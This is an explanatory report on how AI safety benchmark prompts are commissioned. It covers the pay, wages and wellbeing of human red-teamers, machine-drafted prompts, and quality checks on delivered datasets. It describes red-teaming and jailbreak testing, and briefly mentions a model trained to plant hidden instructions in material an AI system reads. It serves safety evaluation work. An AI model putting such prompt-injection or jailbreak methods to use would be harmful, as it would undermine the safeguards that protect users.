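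Tattle's set also has gaps. Only 14 of the hate prompts target men, and Tattle attributes the emphasis on prejudice against minorities to its own feminist work and the experts' backgrounds. Among the sex-related crimes, harassment and assault account for 640 prompts and trafficking for 21. The experts also found it hard to write for the knowledgeable persona in this category, because they thought more naturally as victims or perpetrators than as people trying to get past a filter. A set like this works best as a supplement to a broader one.

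MLCommons also has native speakers check a newer pilot set of more than 7,000 prompts, which combine text and images and are in languages such as Hindi, Tamil and Korean.

### How pay shapes the prompts

A client can pay for time, for each prompt or for winning. Each method rewards a different kind of prompt.

Paying writers per task rewards speed. On Mechanical Turk, Ganguli and colleagues paid $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, however long it took. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for a given group. They could produce many attacks with almost no thought by changing the group and the letter. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the incentive to finish as many tasks as possible in the time available.

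The lower the rate per prompt, the more writers are tempted to reword old prompts instead of inventing new ones. Writers for SEAS, a safety dataset from the Chinese company Meituan and a Beijing university, reportedly earned 2 yuan (about 28 US cents) for each accepted prompt. At that rate, a writer who spends 15 minutes inventing a believable situation for each prompt would earn 8 yuan an hour, while one who changes a word in an old prompt every minute would earn 120 yuan, as long as the reviewer accepts the results.

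Readers cannot tell from the finished dataset how much the pay rate mattered. For *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2024) combined prompts from crowdsourcing platforms with open datasets and had people rewrite and label the material. The resulting 18,000 entries are sorted by five kinds of risk and nine styles of attack. Some models do much worse on these prompts than on older prompts. Mistral-7B, a small open model, had a violation rate of 48.4% on the SEAS test and 5.4% on a test drawn from Anthropic's crowdworker data. The gap shows how much a model's score can depend on where the prompts came from, but it is weak evidence about the effect of pay, because Diao and colleagues chose the attack styles to be difficult.

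The rule for which prompts earn payment matters as much as the pay rate. If a client pays only for prompts that produce a violation, writers will repeat whatever worked last time, and the violation rate will rise without any change in the model. Paying for every prompt that fits the brief gives writers no reason to look for a weakness. One compromise is to pay for every prompt that fits the brief and add a bonus for an attack that differs from those already in the set.

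Paying people for their time lets them think and talk. Tattle paid its experts by the workshop because it wanted open discussion more than a set number of prompts. Some of the most useful material, including little-known forms of caste-based sexual violence, came up only after long conversations. If Tattle had paid per prompt, an expert who spent half an hour explaining such a practice and left the writing to someone else would have earned nothing for that time.

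A client that pays for time bears the risk of slow work and has to supervise it. For routine work, a piece rate can suit workers too. In an earlier project to label about 8,000 tweets, Tattle paid by the task so that people could take as long as they liked. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) reports interviews in which Tattle's contributors expressed no strong preference for either method. Most of them cared more about the purpose than the money, which is unlikely to be true of people who do data work for a living.

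Prizes are the cheapest method per attempt, since most entrants get nothing. They attract people who enjoy the challenge and will keep trying long after a paid worker would have stopped. But a leaderboard that counts successes encourages entrants to attack the easiest category repeatedly. Organisers can reduce this by giving separate prizes for neglected categories or for attacks that nobody else found.

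### When a few people write most of the prompts

Piece rates and competitions both let a few enthusiasts dominate. In Adversarial Nibbler, the median participant made seven attempts and the most active made 7,161. That person made more attempts than there are prompts in the dataset (6,105), so many attempts never became submissions. Organizers can therefore report a large number of participants even when very few people did much of the work.

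In Anthropic's 2022 dataset, about 50 of the roughly 320 paid crowdworkers wrote most of the attacks. They averaged more than 600 each, and the rest averaged fewer than 30. Some workers were also much better than others at getting harmful responses.

When Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill, their main comparisons between models hardly changed. It probably helped that the software gave each worker a model at random, so no model faced only the best attackers.

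An evaluator who wants to know how often a model fails in general, or whether the prompts cover a hazard category, will learn less from 600 attacks by one person than from 600 by 100 people. One person's attacks reflect a single vocabulary and a single idea of what an attacker would try.

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of prompts per writer. If a client orders 12,000 prompts and allows at most 200 per writer, the vendor needs at least 60 writers. The cap works only if every prompt carries an anonymous writer code. Its drawbacks are that each new writer needs training and the best writers have to stop early. If the data already exists, the client can choose a more balanced sample, as Quaye and colleagues did when they selected their 1,000 prompts from as many participants as possible.

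### What the writers earn

Ganguli and colleagues found that workers on Mechanical Turk could finish at least two sets of conversations an hour, earning $15 to $19. They paid workers on Upwork $20 an hour. Their benchmark was California's minimum wage, which was $15 at the time. Anthropic has since stated a minimum of $16 an hour, below California's 2026 minimum wage of $16.90.

Pay elsewhere in the industry is harder to establish. In 2025 the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and its partners published a survey of 160 US data workers. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median number of paid hours was 29 a week. Many respondents also spent unpaid time waiting for tasks, which lowers their effective hourly wage. For example, someone who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another five hours without pay makes about $12.80 an hour.

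The respondents were volunteers, so workers with complaints may have been more likely to take part. The survey covers all kinds of data work in the United States, so it gives only a rough idea of what writers of harmful prompts earn there, and it does not show what they earn in Kenya or India.

Chandhiramowuli and colleagues cite 2025 ratings by Fairwork, a research project on working conditions, in which only four of 16 online work platforms paid at least the local minimum wage. Tattle set its rate at 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, which Chandhiramowuli and colleagues estimate is roughly ten times the usual rate for data work in India. Even so, one past contributor, an author and technology consultant, declined to join because the pay was too low. Tattle later used money left in the budget to add 932 rupees per workshop.

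Tattle's proposal struck its funder as expensive, and Tattle concluded that it was unlikely to win money for a larger dataset made in the same way. Yet the experts' pay was a modest sum. If all 24 had attended all six workshops, the total would have been:

24 people × 6 workshops × (1,800 + 932) rupees ≈ 393,000 rupees, or about $4,400

That is a little over $2 for each of the 2,014 prompts, and the real figure was lower because not everyone attended every time. The total cost also included facilitators, translators, reviewers and counselling. A client could look for savings there as well as in the writers' pay. Much of the preparation would not have to be repeated for a larger set.

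Low bids are still common. A data worker with almost ten years' experience, who now runs a small data firm, told Chandhiramowuli and colleagues that new companies quote very low rates to win contracts, so firms that want to pay fairly lose out. A client can prevent this by fixing a minimum hourly wage in the call for proposals, so that bidders have to compete on other things. If writers are paid per prompt, the client also needs to time a sample of the work, because hourly pay can fall below the minimum as the brief gets harder.

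### Letting a model write the drafts

A language model can produce thousands of prompts in an afternoon, and some writers use one without telling the client. When a vendor uses one openly, the main question is how much people still shape the prompts.

Quaye and colleagues designed a method that starts from human work. They took the 1,000 balanced prompts from Adversarial Nibbler and studied the notes in which participants had explained their attacks. From these notes they drew seven strategies, such as coded language, vague wording, or a change in the place or the people described. For every prompt and every strategy, four language models wrote five variants each. Software grouped the 20 candidates by meaning and kept four that differed from one another:

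1,000 prompts × 7 strategies × 4 variants = 28,000

The final set has 27,650 prompts, because the models sometimes refused to write variants of especially sensitive ones. Only about 1% are missing, but they cover the worst content. A client who uses models to write prompts about child abuse or weapons could lose a much larger share.

The researchers then gave each prompt to five image generators and used automatic classifiers to check more than 138,000 pictures. Individual classifiers rated between 12% and 36% of the pictures unsafe. Quaye and colleagues describe these rates for the variants as comparable to those for the human prompts. They also concluded that combining a human prompt with a strategy gave more consistent coverage than using either alone.

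The number of places named in the prompts rose from 58 to 535, but the method explains much of this increase. The new set is nearly 28 times as large, and one of the seven strategies told the models to change the place. Swapping Paris for Nairobi adds a place, but the prompt may still lack anything that a person from Nairobi would have thought of. All 27,650 prompts come from 1,000 human ideas, so the method is better for exploring known weaknesses than for finding new ones. The study tested image generators, and chatbots may respond differently to small changes in wording.

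Tattle used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to invent characters and turns of phrase for about 100 prompts on sex-related crimes. The model produced interesting ideas for characters, but the team had to work hard to make the results sound like real people in India. Machine drafting may save less time than it seems to for a client who wants local speech.

In *GPT-Red* (2026), a model trained for red teaming clearly beat human red-teamers at planting hidden instructions in material that an AI system reads. Such a model is well suited to finding weaknesses, but an effective attack may not resemble anything a real user would type.

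### Did people write AILuminate's prompts?

Ghosh and colleagues call the benchmark's prompts "human-created", but Toloka used a language model to draft prompts from 200 expert examples, then had experts check the drafts.

Toloka built its prompts in four layers, which were the hazard category, the persona, the scenario and the technique. A scenario might be that a user with a history of arson pretends to want educational information. The technique was the way the user framed the request, for example as a practical question or as a request for the model's opinion. Every week, Toloka sent a batch to MLCommons for feedback. The English prompts were translated into French in a separate process, with human and automatic checks.

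This is a vendor's advertisement for its own work, and Toloka does not disclose how many experts took part, how long they spent on each prompt, or what share of the drafts they accepted unchanged. If they accepted 90%, the dataset is mostly machine writing with human approval, though "human-created" is closer to the truth if they rewrote most of the drafts. The basic claim that a model generated prompts is still credible, because a company has little reason to exaggerate the role of software in a dataset that its client calls human-created.

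MLCommons' rules also allowed it if suppliers recorded it. Ghosh and colleagues call the prompts "human-created" in a list of limitations, where they explain that the prompts do not come from recordings of real users. They probably meant that companies had made the prompts to order, not that the companies had used no software.

Toloka's account therefore shows that a language model helped write part of AILuminate, but not how much. If Toloka produced its whole share, about a third, by the process it describes, roughly 4,000 of the 12,000 prompts in the official set began as machine drafts or as one of the 200 examples. The number could be higher, depending on how the other two suppliers worked. There is also no public rule for classifying a prompt that a model drafted and a person corrected.

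The prompts may still be good, since a machine draft that an expert has checked may be better than a hurried one from a crowdworker paid per prompt. MLCommons could use metadata it already holds to show whether it matters if a person or a model wrote the prompt. It would need to publish the share of prompts that a model generated and the violation rates for those prompts and for the rest.

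## What the work does to writers and how to protect them

People still have to write the worst harmful prompts, because language models sometimes refuse to. Researchers have long documented distress among content moderators, who view harmful material, but inventing it may hurt people in a different way.

### Thinking as the offender

When a hazard category covers the grooming of children, a writer has to work out what the groomer wants, how that person would ask a chatbot for help and, if the brief calls for a conversation, what to try after a refusal. A moderator who finds a grooming message on a social network, by contrast, decides whether to remove it. Gillespie and colleagues write that an effective red teamer needs an "antagonistic imagination", and that success depends on uncovering increasingly harmful material. A writer who does the job well can therefore feel ashamed of the result.

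Psychologists use the term moral injury for the lasting guilt or shame that can follow from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. A prompt writer with a moral injury may wonder what sort of person could have thought of such a thing, whereas someone who has watched a violent video may keep seeing it. In the Boston Globe in 2024, two red teamers, Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, described the "deep emotional toll" of the work.

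In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case that red teaming is a workplace hazard. They divide the work into four activities and compare each with an older occupation.

| Activity | Comparable occupation | Problem reported there | Protection to borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a malicious user | Actors | Mixing up the character's thoughts with one's own | Routines for leaving the role |
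| Imagining who could get hurt | Therapists and social workers | Compassion fatigue | Varied assignments |
| Recording the harmful output | Conflict photographers | Trauma from dwelling on the material | Personal limits on exposure |
| Doing it again | Content moderators | Distress that builds up | Support from colleagues |

The comparison with actors fits prompt writing best. Pendse and colleagues cite actors who had their characters' nightmares, and others who played depressed or dying patients for medical trainees and then developed similar symptoms. These are individual cases, and nobody counted the actors who played murderers for years without such effects. The comparison could also understate the risk. Unlike actors, who perform someone else's script for an audience that knows it is a performance, prompt writers make up the lines themselves and are often not allowed to tell anyone about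 them.

Pendse and colleagues also argue that taking part does more damage than watching. Their main evidence is that war veterans who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than those who had not, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. Slaughterhouse workers also have high rates of depression and intrusive thoughts. This evidence may not apply to prompt writers, who don't kill or hurt anyone and are trying to prevent harm.

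An experiment with an imaginary victim is closer to the writers' situation. Slater and colleagues repeated Stanley Milgram's study of obedience in virtual reality, where participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner whenever she answered wrongly. The participants knew that she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. Those who communicated with her only through text reacted too, though less strongly. So knowing that a victim is fictional doesn't fully protect people from stress, and text can be enough to cause it. But stress during an experiment is very different from guilt that lasts for months. The argument gives employers good reason to take precautions, but it doesn't show how many writers will be harmed.

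### What studies of red teamers have found

There is little direct evidence of how writing harmful prompts affects the writers. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who work with harmful content and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023, then held workshops with 14. Most were moderators or labellers, and only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did any red teaming.

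Some of the interviews closely fit the idea of moral injury. One red teamer read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there use language, then brought that language back to the team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at red teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves. Another red teamer liked working from a prepared list of prompts because they could think "okay, I didn't come up with this". This suggests that coming up with harmful prompts is a burden in itself. It also gives clients a reason to use machine drafts where a model will write them, though a person still has to read the results.

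The workshop participants were less convinced about moral injury, which was among the three challenges, out of eleven, that they agreed with least. Only one of them listed AI testing as a role, so the group may have been thinking mainly of moderation and labelling.

Survey respondents also reported milder effects than the interviewees did. They rated their sleep 3.46 out of 5 on average, between fair and good, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. People with more exposure tended to sleep worse, with poor sleep correlating at 0.36 with weekly hours and 0.43 with uninterrupted hours per day. The second correlation corresponds to about 18% of the variation in sleep. The hours may not be the cause, since people with the longest stretches may also have had the worst material or the least secure jobs.

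Red teamers in the survey had much less exposure to harmful content than the other respondents. They spent a median of 15 hours a week on it, in stretches of an hour and a half, while 61% of all respondents spent 30 to 40 hours a week. The survey therefore can't show how full-time prompt writing affects people.

The wellbeing survey by Ganguli and colleagues, from Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming project, covered reviewing finished transcripts, which is closer to rating than to writing. The results suggest that people can read such conversations without much distress, but they don't show how the people who wrote the attacks felt. Pendse and colleagues nevertheless cite the survey as a sign that the project's red teamers felt positive about their tasks.

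The most careful measurements come from *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a South Korean study of 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as inferior. In a session of two to two and a half hours, each participant tried to make a chatbot express that prejudice. Before and after the session, they filled in standard questionnaires on mood, self-esteem and their view of their own group.

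Afterwards, the participants in Kim and colleagues' study were more distressed and thought less of their group, and five of the 20 had worrying responses. They also reported a stronger sense of agency, because they felt they were protecting others like them. The researchers had already turned away seven applicants with signs of trauma, so an unscreened group might have reacted more strongly. But the study had no comparison group, and questionnaires at the end of a session can't show whether the distress lasted. The distress probably had a different cause from moral injury, because these participants drew out insults against themselves. A client who recruits writers from targeted communities, as Tattle did for its Hindi prompts, should expect this second kind of strain.

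The results differ partly because the working conditions do. Anthropic's writers chose their own topics and could avoid anything that upset them. Kim and colleagues' volunteers knew the topic in advance and attended once. More than three-quarters of the *AURA* respondents were full-time employees, and the researchers reached many of them through their employers. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) reports much worse outcomes, including post-traumatic stress and drug dependency, among 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, many of them on exploitative contracts.

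Findings about harm also depend on who answers. A survey of current staff misses the people who quit because they couldn't bear the work, while campaigners and journalists are more likely to hear from people with complaints. The share of prompt writers who suffer lasting harm is probably between what these two kinds of source suggest, but nobody has published an estimate.

### Covalen's workers in Dublin

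The most detailed accounts of prompt writing as a full-time job come from AI annotators at Covalen, the vendor in Meta's Cannes project. In July 2025 the Irish news site The Journal published interviews with these annotators, who wrote prompts for training Meta's Llama models. Some had spent entire shifts posing as paedophiles looking for abuse material, or as suicidal people asking how to kill themselves. The aim was to teach the models not to help with such requests.

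One Covalen worker described dreams of being the victim and, "far worse", of being the perpetrator. The theory of moral injury would predict such dreams, but Covalen also moderates violent footage for Meta, so they could come from either moderation or prompt writing. In the Irish Examiner's *AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online* (September 2026), a former annotator who had done the job for 14 months described the writing similarly, saying that trainers had to "think like a predator".

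Workers also told The Journal that Covalen had cut their wellness breaks and meal entitlements. Meta replied that it requires outsourcing firms to provide on-site support, such as access to mental health resources. Even if it does, that doesn't answer the complaint about breaks, because support is little help to workers who have no time to use it.

The layoffs began a few months later. In November 2025, according to The Journal's *Staff at Irish Meta client firm told 400 jobs at risk*, Covalen told more than 310 annotators, along with quality analysts, managers and support staff, that their jobs were at risk. It offered only the redundancy pay that Irish law requires. The Journal reported that in April 2026 Covalen announced another 720 roles were at risk, more than 500 of them in AI annotation. Eurofound (2026), an EU agency that records large job losses, lists about 700 jobs for that round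 and 300 for the one before. The Journal had put Covalen's Irish workforce at about 2,000.

Meta had announced in March that it would rely more on AI and less on outside suppliers for moderation. RTÉ's *Covalen workers protest at Meta's HQ in Dublin* reports that members of the Communications Workers' Union protested over the redundancies in May.

Job insecurity weakens every other protection. A foreign worker on a general employment permit in Ireland has six months to find another job after a layoff, and then needs a new permit that costs €1,000. The former annotator also objected to "cooling-off periods", which stop other agencies from placing a laid-off worker with the same company for six months. A worker in that position is unlikely to refuse an assignment, even if the contract allows it.

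These accounts come from a small number of people, some anonymous and some in dispute with their employer. They are good evidence that a large vendor assigned such work for whole shifts, but they don't show how many annotators became ill.

### Lawsuits over psychological harm

Workers have sued the vendor Scale AI in the US over traumatic content, the news agency AFP (2025) reported in October. The company replied that it warns workers in advance, lets them stop at any time and gives them access to a health hotline. A judgment could help establish whether such measures are enough, while a settlement would pay the plaintiffs without setting a standard for other vendors.

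Moderators have been bringing such cases for longer, with discouraging results. Facebook moderators in Kenya sued Meta after losing their jobs. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) concluded that technology companies and their contractors have largely avoided accountability. These companies can afford long cases, bind workers with secrecy agreements and move the jobs to another country. AFP notes that Kenya has no law on data annotation. A prompt writer who wants to sue faces the same obstacles, and the claim is harder to prove because the client owns the brief and the prompts that could support it.

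### What protection costs

Vendors don't publish prices for protecting their writers, but a client can roughly estimate the cost. If 60 writers were hired to produce 12,000 prompts at ten minutes a prompt and $20 an hour, the writing would take 2,000 hours and cost $40,000.

| Protection | Assumption | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure before consent | A paid half-hour briefing for each writer | $600 |
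| Opt-outs on full pay | 5% of paid hours go unused | $2,000 |
| Rotation | An hour of training in another hazard category for each writer | $1,200 |
| Debriefing | 15 minutes after every three hours of writing | $3,300 |
| Counselling | Half of the writers attend four sessions at $100 | $12,000 |
| Monitoring | Four five-minute questionnaires for each writer | $400 |
| Total | | $19,500 |

The total is about $1.60 per prompt, not counting managers' time. Counselling makes up most of it, and everything else adds less than a fifth to the cost of the writing. Using 20 writers instead of 60 would cut the cost of counselling by two-thirds if the same share of them attended, but each would write for 100 hours instead of 33.

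### Disclosure before consent

Writers need a description of the work before they can consent to it. "Sensitive content" is too vague, because it could mean a few swear words. In the *AURA* workshops, a participant whose team was hiring called the team's job description "absurdly vague". A useful notice tells writers what they will do as well as what they will see, for example: "You will write messages in the voice of an adult who wants to abuse a child, for up to three hours a day." It should also say that some people have trouble sleeping or feel guilty afterwards.

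In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) examined why such warnings are often missing. They interviewed 23 people who design sensitive tasks for crowdwork platforms, nine of whom had commissioned harmful prompts or similar attacks. Most of the designers felt responsible for the workers, but they had no common standard to follow.

Some designers assumed that people who spend most of their time online had already seen every kind of disturbing content. Others worried that a clear warning would put workers off and delay the project. One designer reused a supervisor's template unchanged out of habit. Rules made little difference if nobody enforced them. One designer's company had guidelines on informing workers, but ignoring them would have had "no consequences". The academics in the group all had exemptions from the stricter rules on research with human subjects.

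Several designers gave a scientific reason for not telling workers beforehand that a task is about bias, which is that workers who know may look for bias and find more than they otherwise would. This is a fair concern when a researcher wants people's spontaneous reactions to a text. It hardly applies to prompt writing, because the brief has to name the harm and the writer will learn of it either before or after accepting the job.

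The evidence that warnings prevent harm is anecdotal. One designer heard from a worker who said the content "gave him PTSD", and another heard from a worker who was glad of a warning. Qian and colleagues did not measure distress with and without a warning. Workers' right to refuse is sufficient reason for disclosure, even without a proven effect on health.

A client may also want to screen applicants for existing trauma, as Kim and colleagues did. That means asking people about their mental health while they are hoping for a job. An independent clinician could do the screening and tell the vendor only which categories to avoid.

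### Opt-outs, rotation and time limits

A writer should be able to refuse one hazard category and keep working on the others. Someone who has survived sexual abuse may have no trouble with prompts about copyright or weapons. Writers must also be able to refuse without losing pay. One designer in *Locating Risk* assured workers that leaving halfway would not affect them negatively, but workers who left would lose their pay, which makes stopping hardest for those who most need the money.

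No study has compared paid with unpaid opt-outs. Paying writers who opt out costs little, but refusals affect the dataset. If 50 of 60 writers decline to write prompts about child exploitation, the other ten must write the whole quota, so each has more exposure to the material and the prompts are less varied. The vendor should therefore ask writers which categories they would refuse before it promises a number of prompts, and it may need specialists for the categories that few will accept.

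Time limits have somewhat better support. In *AURA*, uninterrupted hours had a stronger link with poor sleep than weekly hours did. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators in which those who saw distressing content more often were more distressed. These are correlations from work that mostly involved viewing harmful content rather than writing it, and nobody has tested a particular limit for writers. The red teamers worked a median of an hour and a half at a stretch, which is a sensible starting point for a limit but hasn't been shown to be safe.

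Rotation means giving a writer different hazard categories, or mixing writing with other tasks. Pendse and colleagues recommend it because a varied caseload seems to protect social workers against compassion fatigue. But a writer who changes category every week never gets to know one well. Rotation can also spread the worst material across more people, so a client has to decide whether light exposure for many writers is better than heavy exposure for a few.

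The tools that protect moderators, such as blurring images, turning off colour and muting sound, are less useful for writers, who have to think up the harmful material themselves. These tools can only shield them from the model's replies.

### Debriefing, counselling and monitoring

To leave a role behind, actors de-role by doing something that reminds them who they are without the character, and debrief by talking with others about how it felt to play the part. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teamers could use a separate computer profile for the malicious user, and meet afterwards to discuss how it felt when an attack worked. This is meant to show writers that their colleagues have the same reactions, and that being good at the job doesn't make them bad people.

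Some evidence suggests that talking about the work helps. Pendse and colleagues cite a study in which moderators who talked to colleagues had less distress. A red teamer in Zhang and colleagues' study valued group therapy because the others were going through much the same thing. But people in better health may talk more, and trials with accident and assault victims have not shown that a single debriefing session prevents post-traumatic stress. Debriefing should therefore be voluntary and regular, not a compulsory meeting after a bad day. Secrecy agreements can stop writers from talking, so the contract should state that they may discuss their feelings about the work with colleagues, family and therapists.

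The evidence on counselling is mixed. The same study of moderators linked the availability of mental health services to lower distress, but found no significant link between using them and distress. The most distressed people are the most likely to seek counselling, which could hide a benefit. In *AURA*, everyone surveyed had access to professional support, and those who used it rated its usefulness 3.9 out of 5, but only five of the nine red teamers had tried it. Moderators in other research feared that a counsellor would report them to their employer or be traumatised by hearing what they had seen.

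These arrangements often don't cover contract workers. One interviewee told Zhang and colleagues that the wellbeing sessions "are not for vendors". Pendse and colleagues mention a moderator without adequate health insurance who had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see a psychiatrist. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists a lack of mental health protections among the problems of data workers in the United States.

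A client can close this gap by paying an independent provider directly for a fixed number of counselling sessions, which writers can use for, say, a year after the contract ends. A year is a guess, since no study has followed prompt writers after they left. But Zhang and colleagues heard of effects that persisted long after the exposure, and a worker whose counselling ends with the job has no help with those effects or with losing the job. If the client pays in advance, a layoff or the vendor's bankruptcy can't cancel the sessions.

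Monitoring shows whether the other measures are working. Each writer can fill in a short questionnaire on sleep, mood and guilt before starting and then every week or two. The questionnaires are cheap, but writers will hide their distress if a manager can see their answers. An outside provider should collect the answers and give the client only group results. Conflict photographers instead monitor themselves privately, learning to recognise how stress changes their behaviour, emotions, sense of purpose and physical state.

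The vendor also has to get feedback from workers who leave early. One platform in *Locating Risk* showed its feedback form only to workers who finished the task, so anyone who quit in distress never saw it. A designer got around a similar problem by making a feedback form pop up whenever someone tried to leave early. Another designer had stopped collecting feedback because they believed workers would exaggerate. Without feedback, a client will find few problems even if there are many.

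### What distress does to the prompts

Poor protection may also damage the data that the client is paying for, though most of the evidence for this is indirect.

Writers may tone down their prompts. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes 11 red teamers who thought aloud while they created personas and used them to write attacks. They were more reluctant to escalate harmful content when they wrote as "I" than when they described the persona from outside. This is the closest anyone has come to observing the effect, but the study did not show that distress caused the reluctance or that the reluctance changed a model's violation rate.

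Writers' discomfort could have a large effect on the score. Suppose a model breaks the policy on 8% of full-strength prompts in a category and on 2% of milder ones. If uneasy writers tone down half of the prompts, the violation rate falls from 8% to 5%, and the model looks safer than it is. Toning down prompts could also raise the rate, because a model may answer a milder request that looks innocent but refuse a blunt one.

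Writers may avoid subjects that upset them, which would leave gaps in the data, but nobody has measured how often this happens. When writers choose their own topics, as Anthropic's did, a gap could also mean that they knew nothing about a subject or never thought of it. If writers can opt out of categories, the vendor can count the refusals in each one and see which gaps come from avoidance. Without that option, a writer who can't face a subject may fill the quota with short, similar prompts. One designer in *Locating Risk* reported getting more short and vague answers after failing to warn workers properly, but this is one person's impression, and the answers were not necessarily harmful prompts.

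Long exposure may have the opposite effect and make people too tolerant. An *AURA* interviewee warned that becoming hardened to harmful content "can cloud [their] judgment". If writers also rate the model's replies, they might after six months let violations pass that would have shocked them at first. Pendse and colleagues add that persistent, uncontrollable stress can limit creativity, which would make attacks less inventive. They leave testing this on red teamers to future research.

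Turnover is easier to observe than its effect on prompts. Covalen's layoffs put the jobs of hundreds of trained annotators at risk within six months. New writers have to learn the brief, and they word prompts differently. If a client tests one model before a staff change and the next model after it, part of the difference in violation rates may come from the new writers.

A client can check for several of these effects without exposing anyone to worse conditions. If each prompt has an anonymous writer code and a time stamp, the client can compare prompts from the first and last hours of a shift, or from a writer's first and fourth weeks in a category. If the prompts become shorter, milder or more alike as writers put in more hours, the client has reason to shorten shifts for the quality of the prompts, apart from any concern for the writers.

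## Checking the prompts that are delivered

When the vendor delivers the prompts, the client has to decide whether to accept them, send some back or refuse to pay. Mistakes at this point are hard to notice later, because a harmless answer to a muddled request improves a chatbot's safety score just as much as a refusal of a clear request for help with a crime.

MLCommons has published only a short account of how it checked AILuminate's prompts. Other benchmark makers describe individual steps in more detail, and together these accounts suggest a procedure with six checks.

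### The order of the checks

Software can run the first five checks on the whole delivery and pass doubtful cases to a person. The sixth needs human reviewers from the start, so it comes last, after the obvious faults are gone.

| Check | Defect it catches | Defect it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Format and metadata | Empty or cut-off prompts, blank fields | False entries, such as "no AI used" |
| 2. Category and persona | A fraud prompt under "hate", a naive user who claims to be a safety researcher | A category full of prompts about one crime |
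| 3. A clear request that a model could answer harmfully | Missing details, false premises, harmless questions | Clear requests that no real user would make |
| 4. Novelty | Copies from public datasets | Prompts the vendor has sold privately to someone else |
| 5. Legality | Illegal or hazardous material in the prompt | A lawful prompt that draws an illegal answer |
| 6. Human review of a sample | Odd wording, bad translation, mistakes by the software | Rare defects, and any that reviewers aren't looking for |

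*MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on medical AI, also checks structure, length and metadata first, and the later checks depend on these. For example, if the persona field is blank, nobody can tell whether the prompt suits its persona. Some format rules are easy to automate, such as the 500-character limit in *SSP-Bench* (2026), another safety benchmark.

To check the categories, a language model can sort the prompts without seeing the vendor's labels, and a person can then read the prompts where the model and the vendor disagree. The novelty check compares the delivered prompts with public datasets and the vendor's earlier work. Finding near-copies within the delivery requires separate measures of similarity. The legality check comes before human review so that reviewers don't open material they may not lawfully possess.

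The client should record the reason for each rejection, along with the prompt's category and the anonymous writer code. If most of the rejected prompts come from two writers, the vendor can retrain those two. Replacement prompts have to go through all six checks, because a writer in a hurry may fix an unclear prompt by copying a clear one.

### Requests that no model can answer harmfully

The third check draws mostly on *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The paper reviewed the prompts that researchers were using to test jailbreaks and found that many could not show whether a jailbreak worked.

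Some prompts lacked necessary information, such as one that asked "Do I have cancer based on these symptoms?" without listing any. Another prompt asked for classified information about nuclear weapons, which no model should have. A third asked for ways to take marijuana without smoking it. Marijuana use is legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answered. In AdvBench, a popular set of 520 prompts written by a language model, 24 asked for bomb-making instructions.

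These faults can raise or lower the violation rate. A model can't break the policy by answering a question about missing symptoms, so such prompts usually lower the rate. But if the judge counts every response that isn't a refusal as a violation, the same prompts raise it. The marijuana question also raises it under such a judge, although the model has done nothing wrong.

Souly and colleagues selected 313 prompts for their benchmark, StrongREJECT, that were distinct, simple enough for a moderately capable model to answer and detailed enough for a person to judge the answer easily. They also required that someone with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. This limits the danger of publishing a model's responses, since they contain little that a reader couldn't find anyway. But it also prevents the benchmark from showing whether a model provides hard-to-find knowledge,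 so a client worried about expert help with weapons needs a different test.

Later work has adopted some of these criteria, but the problem remains. The instructions for *SSP-Bench* require every prompt to be self-contained, realistic and different from its source material. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) still used AdvBench, but only 50 of its requests, with duplicates removed. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which applies a statistical method from educational testing, flagged faulty safety items in a newer benchmark. One prompt is a question about why brown rice cannot speak correct English. The answer marked as correct gives "brown rice" an invented slang meaning, while the answer marked as worse explains that the question makes no sense.

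A reviewer can catch most of these faults by describing, in one sentence, a response that would break the policy. For the question about getting into a cinema without a ticket, the description would be "a plan for slipping past the staff". If nobody can write such a description, the prompt should go back to the vendor.

Whether a prompt is worth keeping depends on the client's policy. The AILuminate guidance described by Ghosh and colleagues allows a model to share common knowledge, at about the level of a search engine, unless the user shows malicious intent. A neutral question about how pickpockets choose their victims will rarely produce a violation under that guidance, however good the prompt looks. A client with a stricter policy might keep it.

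### What a spot check can rule out

Fifteen volunteers each read 30 to 50 of AILuminate's prompts to check them for realism. If no two volunteers read the same prompt, they covered 450 to 750 prompts in four languages. Ghosh and colleagues write that all suppliers "generally satisfied" the quality checks, but they give no counts. The word "generally" suggests that the volunteers found some problems.

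Even a perfect result would have left room for defects. Suppose a share p of all prompts is defective and the volunteers read n prompts at random. The chance that they find no defect is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get the highest defect rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is called the rule of three. The table applies it to AILuminate's spot checks, assuming that the volunteers divided their reading evenly and found nothing wrong.

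| Group | Prompts read | Defect rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 450 to 750 | 0.7% to 0.4% |
| One vendor | 150 to 250 | 2% to 1.2% |
| One language | about 112 to 188 | 2.7% to 1.6% |
| One vendor in one language | about 38 to 63 | 8% to 5% |

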